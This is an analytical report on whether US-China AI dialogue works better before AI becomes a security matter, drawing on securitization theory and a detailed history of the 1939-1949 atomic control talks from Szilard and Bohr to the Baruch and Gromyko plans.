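# International dialogue on AI before security rivalry sets the terms: historical precedents and obstacles

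## What a dialogue channel is, and why timing might matter

International dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) is the exchange of information and views between countries about what AI systems can do, what dangers they bring and how each government plans to handle them. Diplomats conduct some of it, and scientists and scholars the rest. Allies do this routinely, but rivals find it harder, especially the United States and China, because each also sees AI as a source of military and economic power over the other. Many scholars and former officials therefore advise the two governments to open lines of communication early, before each comes to treat AI mainly as a national security issue.

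That advice depends on an idea about timing, and the history of other technologies offers a partial test of it. Physicists sought talks on the atomic bomb in 1944, a year before the first test. In later decades, governments or scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear testing, Antarctica, germ weapons, reactor safety and cyber operations, and by 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI. Some of these talks began while the subject was still new, others long after governments had become secretive about it.

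### Kinds of channel

A dialogue channel is a standing way for people in rival states to exchange information on a subject. Unlike a treaty, it requires no promises, though it may lead to a treaty or help maintain one. Diplomats classify channels mostly by who takes part.

In official talks, or Track 1, representatives speak for their governments. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) reports that they agreed to discuss areas of concern and to describe their domestic approaches to AI risk. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scientists, scholars or former officials who do not speak for any government. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019.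 According to Brookings (2025), a former US undersecretary of defence has led the American delegation. In Track 1.5, serving officials attend in a private capacity with outside experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, gives the example of the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which ran from 2004 to 2019 and included think-tank experts, retired officials, and serving government and military officials.

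Governments can also appoint an expert group to work on a single technical question, as they did in 1958, when scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. Or they can set up a permanent direct line for urgent messages, such as the hotline Washington and Moscow installed in 1963.

An unofficial channel matters to governments only if someone reports its results to them. A practitioner quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, who helps run a Middle East dialogue, has three or four people working to brief officials after meetings. Unofficial (Track 2) talks can lead to official agreements, as they did with the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. NTI notes that such talks can continue when official ties are dormant or strained. The best time for a Track 2 meeting may therefore differ from the best time for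 an official (Track 1) one, and advice to "start early" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of channel.

### How a subject becomes a security matter

Security framing means treating a subject mainly as a threat to the state, which justifies secrecy and exceptional measures. Scholars call this process securitization. The standard account is Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which starts from the idea that danger alone does not make something a security issue. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025), yet most societies accept the accidents and have built surveillance programmes and fought wars in response to terrorism.

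In their account, someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, first declares that something people value faces a threat to its survival. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a nation's identity or the climate. The three scholars call this declaration a securitizing move. It succeeds only if an audience, either the public or other members of the elite, accepts both the threat and the proposed remedy. The government can then take exceptional measures outside the ordinary rules of politics. Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* lists the speaker's legitimacy and a favourable setting among the conditions that help a move succeed. Desecuritization can reverse the process by returning an issue to normal bargaining. The Copenhagen School, as the three scholars and their colleagues became known, generally preferred that outcome.

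For AI, the sequence might begin with a president declaring that the country's survival depends on leading in AI, and the legislature agreeing. The government then classifies research, restricts exports of advanced chips and screens foreign scientists. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how domestic policy choices that had several legitimate answers turn into yes-or-no questions of national survival. A similar effect on diplomacy is likely, because a government can trade away a commercial advantage more easily than something it has told its citizens they cannot live without. The security dilemma makes diplomacy harder still. When one state arms or restricts exports to protect itself, its rival cannot tell whether the purpose is defensive and takes precautions of its own, which leaves both less safe.

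To say that talks came before or after security framing, we need a date for that framing, and the 1998 version of the theory is too simple to supply one reliably. Later scholars, whose work Baele and Thomson survey, objected that securitization often proceeds without a major speech, through new agencies, shared databases and professional routines. Measures in force, such as secrecy laws and export controls, are therefore better evidence than speeches that security framing has hardened. It may also harden at different times, and over different dangers, in two rival states. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, finds that Chinese institutions treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with broad, state-centred regulation.

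### Experts, and the cost of waiting

Much of the hope for early talks rests on scientists. The kind of group that advocates have in mind is usually called an epistemic community, the name Haas (1992) gave it in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. It is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, tests for whether knowledge is valid, and a common policy project. Its members may come from several disciplines and countries.

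According to Haas, experts gain influence because leaders facing a technical problem often do not know where their country's interest lies and turn to them for advice. The experts may name the interest outright or explain the problem so that leaders can work it out themselves. If experts in two rival countries hold the same beliefs about cause and effect, their governments may adopt compatible policies. Experts can make their influence last by gaining posts inside ministries.

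Haas acknowledged that the distribution of power between states still strongly influences how far governments follow their experts. One study in the same issue, of economists who planned the post-war monetary order, found that expert agreement counted only in areas removed from the political fight. Haas also observed that leaders often ask for help only after a crisis or shock. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticized most later research for looking narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases.

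Waiting until experts know more about a technology can make it harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, industries, armies and habits have grown up around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. This is Collingridge's dilemma, or the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling reviewed it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* in light of current concerns about responsible innovation.

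*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, applies the dilemma to nuclear weapons. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. By the time most agreed that it did, the arrangements around it had made it hard to remove. The author thinks the same might be true of AI.

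*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and the power of actors to steer technology. The assumption about power looks especially doubtful between rivals, since neither government can steer a technology that the other is also developing. The paper also notes that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and looked for ways to keep a technology controllable. That suggests a modest purpose for early diplomatic talks, which might keep later choices open without settling any rules.

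### The claim

This report tests the claim that rival states find talks easier before they settle into treating an issue as a security matter. Both American and Chinese sources make versions of it. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* draws on experience in cybersecurity to urge both countries to set clear guidelines early for AI-generated media in politics. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, an opinion article in a Chinese state magazine, Xiao (2026) warns of a "narrowing window" as AI moves into weapons and nuclear decision-making.

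One reason to believe the claim is that a new field has fewer secrets. Hatz's (2025) review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. That risk is smaller when governments have classified little. AI once seemed to have this advantage. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) described it as more international, widely held and public than early nuclear technology. The advantage may be shrinking, since by 2026 Anthropic was limiting the release of its model Claude Mythos.

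Timing might also matter because agencies, budgets and firms come to depend on a rivalry over time, which gives the people who work for those agencies and firms reason to resist better relations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* found that major American AI companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security when they advised the government on its AI plan. It is harder to show that such language changes what diplomats can do, and any evidence of that would have to come from the historical cases.

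Scientists from rival countries may also still be in contact. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Singer (2025) writes that international cooperation in AI research remains common even between geopolitical rivals, though some people already regard it as a security risk. Singer considers research on verification, or how one party checks that another keeps an agreement, among the more suitable areas for joint work. A government that later forbids such contact breaks up the epistemic community on which Haas's explanation depends.

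Advocates sometimes conflate this claim with the claim that states should build channels before a *crisis*. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue for the second. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea, and they conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. That channel is between two militaries and covers military matters, so if it has lasted, it is evidence that talks can work long after security framing has set in.

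### The rival claims

Some scholars think that states bargain seriously only when neither can hope to win. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If they are right, starting early makes agreement harder, because the side that is ahead will offer terms that the side behind cannot accept.

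The dates are compatible with that view. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists the first large-scale use of chemical weapons in 1915, a ban on their use in 1925, and a comprehensive convention in 1993. For nuclear weapons, it lists the first use in 1945 and the treaty of 1968. But these dates show when governments finished treaties, not when useful talks could have begun, and slow diplomacy would produce long gaps with or without parity.

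A crisis might have the same effect as parity. In a passage reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive, or when people sense a rupture in international affairs. Haas's explanation is that during a shock, leaders no longer know which allies or strategies will keep them in power, and established procedures may break down, so new ideas meet less resistance.

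Early talks may also lack a clear subject, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict. An article in China-US Focus says the American and Chinese governments assess AI risks differently and expect different things from dialogue, and it recommends clearer goals, narrower topics and preparatory Track 2 meetings. It also says official talks tend to stall over technology restrictions and sanctions, which looks more like a result of starting late. The 2024 Geneva talks may have had both problems.

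The sharpest disagreement is over whether shared fear helps start talks. If it does, some security framing is useful. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, took the security concerns around Claude Mythos as a signal that the US and Chinese governments should begin a dialogue. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (2025) goes further, arguing that efforts to protect humanity from nuclear catastrophe succeed only if states see them as serving their own national security.

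The political scientist Nathan Sears offered a way to sort out this dispute. He built on macrosecuritization, a concept Buzan and Wæver developed in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) to describe security framing on a scale larger than a single state or region. Sears's dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, asked why states so often fail to act against threats to humankind, and concluded that this depended mainly on whether the great powers were in consensus or in rivalry. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies his work to AI, adds that joint action tends to fail when leaders present such a threat as a matter of national security, while a framing around all of humanity favours restraint and collaboration. Two countries may therefore agree to talk because they fear an accident that would hurt both, but fear of the other's lead may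 keep them from talking. One government can have both fears at once, which makes them harder to tell apart in historical records than in theory.

### Five questions for the cases

The same five questions apply to each historical episode.

1. Did the channel open before or after security framing hardened? Secrecy rules, export controls and military programmes give the date.
2. What did each side have to give up? Sharing a safety manual costs much less than surrendering a monopoly, and cheap talks may succeed at any time.
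3. Could each side check that the other complied? Where it could not, a failure may have had little to do with timing.
4. Who took part? Officials can commit a government and scientists can often explain a problem better, but a meeting of the two may misfire. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the delegations at Geneva in 2024 "a mismatch".
5. What happened to the channel in the next crisis? A line that goes dead when relations sour has failed at the moment of greatest need.

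The answers deserve some caution. There are only about a dozen usable cases, and historians remember them because they ended in a treaty or a famous failure. Talks that nobody proposed, or that faded after one meeting, have left little trace. The cases also aren't independent, because the same two superpowers appear in most of them and people carried lessons from one to the next. For example, physicists who had worked on the bomb later attended the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met from 1957. An easy subject might also both attract early talks and produce agreement, which would make starting early look more effective than it was.

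Zaidi and Dafoe warn that early atomic diplomacy is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They judge its failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They recommend giving less weight to the outcome and studying the decisions along the way: what leaders knew, whom they consulted and which offers they took seriously. They also note that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear work, and that nuclear tests are easier to detect from outside than progress in AI. Because of these differences, a pattern that holds across every nuclear case might not hold for AI.

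## 1939 to 1949: Talks on the atomic bomb are proposed, held and lost

In early 1939, before any government had a serious bomb programme, scientists made their first attempt to manage the atomic bomb across borders, through secrecy. In January physicists in New York learned that colleagues in Europe had discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. If each fission releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had been thinking about such a reaction since 1933.

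Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on the question until they knew how dangerous it was. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). On 2 February Szilard wrote anyway to Frédéric Joliot, who ran a strong nuclear laboratory in Paris. In the letter, preserved in their correspondence, he said that extremely dangerous bombs might be possible and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

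On 31 March, two weeks after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Fermi agreed to go along with the majority. Joliot and his collaborators replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and said in a second cable that they would publish.

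They had several reasons, according to Weart. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he needed discoveries to attract money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. An American news release had wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with finding the same neutrons first, so they thought the secret was already out. Later in April Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, provided it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. But that would have included German and Soviet laboratories, and Szilard wanted the agreement in order to keep the results from dictatorships.

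On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official uranium research began in both countries.

American physicists did begin withholding fission research a year later, without orders from any official. Szilard withheld a paper in February 1940, and Fermi reluctantly held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. In June, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists could publish on the subject. Withholding the carbon result may have mattered a great deal, because German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to scarce heavy water for their reactors instead.

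The silence also aroused suspicion. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to an anniversary article by Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were working secretly on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start building one. Flerov's letter can't have been the Soviet leadership's only warning. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* dates the first Soviet intelligence reports on the British and American efforts to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Stalin began a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, credits both his scientists and the intelligence reports with prompting him.

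### Bohr's case for telling Moscow

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, reached England in October 1943 and later joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb. Two months before he arrived, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised in the Quebec Agreement not to tell any third party about the bomb without each other's consent. Churchill was thinking mainly of the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, an official American history, describes Churchill's hope that an Anglo-American monopoly would secure the peace after the war.

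Bohr thought the monopoly could not last. In a letter of 22 May 1944, written after he met Churchill, he pointed out that physicists all over the world already knew the principles. He added that the project, though huge, had taken much less effort than anyone expected, which meant that another country could repeat it. In a July memorandum for Roosevelt, he argued that the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations on international control before the bomb was ready. Later, in a passage reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he wrote that early consultation between the wartime allies might have created the mutual confidence they would need on many other matters. He asked for an exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that he gave no details about inspection, raw materials or what would happen to existing weapons.

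Bohr's channel to the two leaders was unreliable. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge and friend of Roosevelt, had asked him to tell Churchill in confidence that the president was deeply concerned about the bomb's consequences and hoped to find a joint way of handling them. The meeting with Churchill went badly, and Bohr wrote afterwards that he might have given the wrong impression. In August he met Roosevelt and left believing that he had made an impact, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had mostly given the president the impression that he might be a security risk. On 22 September, Roosevelt discussed the matter with his science adviser, Vannevar Bush. He mentioned a visit from Frankfurter and apparently claimed not to know what the judge had been talking about (Bush 1944, *Bush's Memo of Conference*).

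By then Roosevelt and Churchill had met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, on 18 or 19 September 1944 (the copies differ) and initialled a short aide-mémoire. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) reproduces its three clauses, which use the British code name for the bomb project. The two leaders rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" with a view to an international agreement, and said that they might use the bomb against Japan. They agreed to continue full collaboration between their countries after the war. They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

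Bohr had proposed a confidential approach to one ally, not telling the world, and the two leaders may never have considered that proposal on its merits. Roosevelt showed the aide-mémoire to none of his advisers, so they had no chance to consider the proposal either. After his death in April 1945, American officials could not find an authenticated copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent it with a covering note, which the State Department later published as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The published version leaves out the clause about Bohr.

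Bush had guessed what Roosevelt was thinking and worried about it. On 30 September 1944 he and James Conant, another senior science administrator, argued in a memorandum to Stimson that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They recommended a free exchange of scientific information through an international body, with inspectors who could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to the president.

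### The bomb becomes public

In the spring of 1945 Stimson set up an Interim Committee of senior officials to advise on the bomb, including what to do about it after the war. Its members disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make Soviet leaders more manageable, and the committee leaned towards his view.

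In June a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the German-born Nobel laureate James Franck, warned the government that no atomic secret would keep for long and that an arms race would follow. The Franck Report urged a public demonstration of the bomb instead of a surprise attack on Japan, arguing that an attack without warning would destroy the trust that any later agreement needed. The government did not take this advice, but the Interim Committee did recommend, at the urging of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others, that President Truman tell the Soviet government about the bomb before using it and perhaps suggest future discussions.

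Truman carried out as little of this as he could. On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam Conference, he walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and said that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not mention atomic energy or future talks. Stalin, who knew about the project from his spies, said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August, Stalin turned the modest Soviet atomic programme into a crash effort.

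Stimson's changing opinions show how unsettled official thinking was. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to demand something substantial in return for atomic information, such as liberal reforms inside the Soviet Union, and in July 1945 he still wanted those reforms as a precondition. He had dropped the demand by 11 September, when he wrote his last memorandum on the subject and proposed a covenant between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviet government would agree not to develop atomic weapons, while the two Western governments would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. He offered no way to check compliance. When the cabinet discussed the memorandum later that month, some present thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his coming retirement may have made it easier for him to argue for an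 idealistic policy, since he risked little by it.

That November, Soviet intelligence officers took advantage of Bohr's openness. In *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (1945), the security chief Lavrenty Beria explained that Bohr was a well-known supporter of international scientific exchange and that this "gave us grounds" for sending a team to Copenhagen. The team pretended to be looking for laboratory equipment that the Germans had stolen. One member, the physicist Yakov Terletsky, met Bohr on 14 and 16 November and asked him questions that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, had helped to prepare in Moscow.

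According to the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), the document came out after Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, alleged in his memoirs that Bohr had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. The document fits that allegation poorly, since officers with a willing source would hardly have needed a cover story. But it supports one fear behind the Hyde Park refusal, that Soviet officials would treat scientific contact as a chance to collect intelligence.

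### From the Bush plan to Acheson-Lilienthal

Bush, meanwhile, had drawn up the first American plan to divide international control into stages. In November 1945 he proposed that a United Nations agency begin by spreading basic scientific information and giving scientists access to research. Inspections would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage. The plan appealed to Byrnes, who had found that possessing the bomb did not help him in negotiations with Soviet diplomats.

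Byrnes took a version of it to the conference of foreign ministers in Moscow that December. State Department officials had loosened the sequence so that one stage could begin before the last had finished, and Byrnes initially left the passages on stages out of the proposal altogether. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back. Senators who felt he had shut them out of the policy began working against him. Stalin nevertheless agreed at the conference to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), which the General Assembly authorised in January 1946. It was the first official channel in which American and Soviet representatives could discuss the bomb regularly.

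The Americans now needed a position to take there. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee to write one, with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted much of the text. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished in March 1946, argued that inspection alone would not work, because a country could run lawful reactors and secretly divert the fuel, and inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant, so that uranium mining by anyone else would in itself break the agreement.

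The Authority would do its own research, because the consultants thought that inspectors who did none would soon fall behind the technology. It would also spread its plants across countries in what they called a "strategic balance", so that no government would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed and each seized the plants on its territory. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding material that would make it useless for bombs, but other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical. The consultants also deliberately avoided the questions of punishment and of the veto in the UN Security Council.

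American distrust of the Soviet Union grew in early 1946. In February newspapers reported a Soviet atomic spy ring in North America, and the American diplomat George Kennan cabled from Moscow that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech in March. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier popular with conservatives in Congress, to represent the United States at the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC).

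### Two plans in opposite order

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but left mining and refining to private companies, and he added swift punishment for violations, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months of its entry into force. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would supervise compliance, both under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

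Baruch concentrated on the veto, as many accounts do. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke such a treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even with war, and no UN vote would stop them. The order of the steps was a harder problem. Baruch wanted a survey of raw materials and a working system of control before American disarmament, while Gromyko wanted disarmament first.

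| Step | Soviet Union reveals or gives up | United States reveals or gives up | If the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch: survey of resources | The size and location of its uranium and thorium deposits | Very little | Americans can estimate Soviet progress and choose targets, and still have their bombs |
| Baruch: Authority takes over dangerous plants | The plants it needs for a first bomb | Plants and technical information, by degrees | The Soviet Union has lost its route to a bomb and faces an armed rival |
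| Baruch: disposal of weapons | Nothing further | Its bombs | The process is complete if the United States keeps its word |
| Gromyko: ban and destruction within three months | A promise, as it has no bombs | All its bombs | The United States has disarmed and cannot tell whether secret Soviet work continues |
| Gromyko: information exchange and supervision | Access to its sites, subject to its own veto | Technical knowledge, and access subject to its own veto | The Soviet Union may have learned enough to build a bomb faster |

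Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He objected that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. Soviet officials also had reason to worry about what Americans might do with a list of sites. Several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher known for his pacifism, argued for threatening war.

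Suppose a government values a completed agreement at *D*, carrying on without one at *S*, and making its concessions only for the other side to stop at *L*, where *D* is the best outcome and *L* the worst. If it puts the probability that the other side will finish at *p*, it should join only when *pD* + (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *S*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds (*S* − *L*)/(*D* − *L*).

Each government had put forward the plan that required it to trust the other less. Invented numbers can show how much trust each would have needed under the other's plan. For the Soviet Union under the Baruch Plan, if *D* is 100, *S* is 40 and *L* is 0, Soviet leaders would need to be more than 40 per cent confident that the Americans would complete the process. If exposing their sites might invite an attack, *L* could be −100, and the threshold would rise to 70 per cent. For the United States, *D*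 is again 100, but *S* is 80, because officials who believed Groves expected an American monopoly for many years. Under Gromyko's plan, with *L* at 0, the Americans would need more than 80 per cent confidence in Soviet good faith. Under Baruch's, they would lose almost nothing if the process stopped early, so *L* could be 78 and the threshold would be about 9 per cent.

Smaller steps would have reduced the loss at any one point, and the State Department's overlapping stages of 1945 attempted something similar. But if an agreement failed, a country could reopen a plant it had closed, but could not take back what it had revealed about where its uranium was. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would probably have seemed an intolerable danger to Stalin, who opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country at all. The Americans also had reason for secrecy, because they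 had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and Soviet planners would have learned from an honest inventory how weak the monopoly was.

### The vote, and the talks after it

Soviet diplomats adjusted their position that autumn. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to his superiors that the Soviet side appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which includes the cables, cautions that Molotov and Stalin may not have wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Criticising Baruch while offering a reasonable alternative was also good propaganda. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration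 had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

At the end of December the UNAEC approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but both the Wilson Center and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) record it as a vote of the Commission. The total of twelve votes and abstentions matches the Commission's membership, whereas the Security Council then had only eleven members. The abstentions therefore were not vetoes. The plan failed because it needed action by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet delegates said they abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

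In March 1947 the Council sent the problem back to the Commission. Two more reports followed, the last in May 1948, when the negotiators admitted they had reached a stalemate. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, records that the General Assembly pressed them to continue and that the talks stopped in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, five years after Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt. Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years was too short, but it was much closer than Groves's estimate of twenty.

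### Nine lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from these years:

1. Radical proposals can become official policy, as much of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan did.
2. People support or oppose international control for different reasons, and their views change, as Stimson's did.
3. Realists, who think first of national power, sometimes support control, and their support may decide whether it becomes policy. It can also be fickle. Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department.
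4. Secrecy and security play a central part. Groves won arguments by pointing out that his opponents lacked his information. Military planners knew so little that in January 1946 they assumed a supply of 196 bombs.
5. Public opinion matters and can be inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it anyway.
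6. Technical experts can shape policy but may strike politicians as naive. After meeting a group of atomic scientists in 1946, Kennan called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".
7. Policymakers muddle through. Baruch rewrote the Acheson-Lilienthal plan partly because he refused to be its "messenger boy".
8. A workable scheme is hard to agree on even when politics are favourable.
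9. Attempts at cooperation carry real risks. Talks might have exposed the secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium, for example.

The fourth lesson, which bears most directly on timing, is that secrecy worsened relations with the Soviet Union and left American officials too ill-informed to judge what they were bargaining with. Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs he had. He had entered the negotiations believing Groves's assurance that the monopoly would last a long time. In the terms of the example above, bad information had raised the value he put on having no agreement.

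The two scholars judge that failure was overdetermined. The problem of stages had no obvious solution, American support was shallow, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and the two governments were quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran. The scholars conclude that better policymaking in 1945 and 1946 would probably not have produced agreement. They can imagine success only if circumstances had been very different, such as if Stalin had died in late 1945 or the two countries had been equal in nuclear and conventional power. The example of equal power supports the rival claim that states bargain seriously only at parity.

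They caution that a single case is limited evidence, that nuclear technology differs from AI, and that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. The shortage of work on Soviet policy matters here because the argument about an earlier approach depends on what Stalin would have done.

### Would an approach in 1944 have gone differently?

Bohr thought that consulting the Soviet Union during the war might have made a decisive difference to trust. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026) describes a related criticism that Oppenheimer made in 1948. He faulted the United States for relying on UN forums that lacked real diplomatic power instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level. Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict does not rule out this view, because they are judging whether better policy could have saved the negotiations of 1945 and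 1946, by which time Stalin had seen what the bomb could do.

Documents from Soviet archives give Bohr's side some support. On 2 October 1944, two weeks after the Hyde Park meeting, the state security commissar Merkulov (1944) wrote to Beria that his agency was continuing to collect information on uranium work abroad, referring to material from 1942 and 1943. So telling Stalin that the project existed would have given away almost nothing. Stalin instead learned through his spies that his allies were hiding it from him. The Soviet programme was also still small. Kurchatov complained to Beria that it lacked support from the political leadership, according to the Wilson Center. Before August 1945 Stalin had committed fewer factories, careers and promises to a bomb, and might have found it easier to accept limits.

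Other evidence points the other way. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. But Gromyko was recalling 1946, when he had defended Soviet policy, and his account is weaker evidence about 1944. Beria's operation against Bohr also came after Hiroshima, but the habit of treating scientific exchange as a source of intelligence was older. An approach in 1944 would have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima, which turned Stalin's small programme into a crash effort, only if it had changed American war plans.

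Nobody asked Stalin, so we don't know how he would have answered. It seems likely that Bohr's first step would have done the Americans and British little harm, and that refusing it gained them very little security. There is much less evidence that it would have led to international control. Bohr did not solve the problem of stages, and neither did the governments that later worked on it full-time.

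### The five questions

This decade offers less evidence about the timing of talks than its reputation suggests. Szilard made the only proposal that came before governments imposed secrecy, and he wanted friendly laboratories to keep results from rivals. Bohr is the usual example of an early warning, but he spoke a year after the Quebec Agreement, when a vast secret project was already under way. When the UNAEC first met, one side had bombs and the other was racing to build them. Nobody tried open talks between rivals before security rivalry set the terms, so the failure of 1946 is little evidence of whether such talks would have worked.

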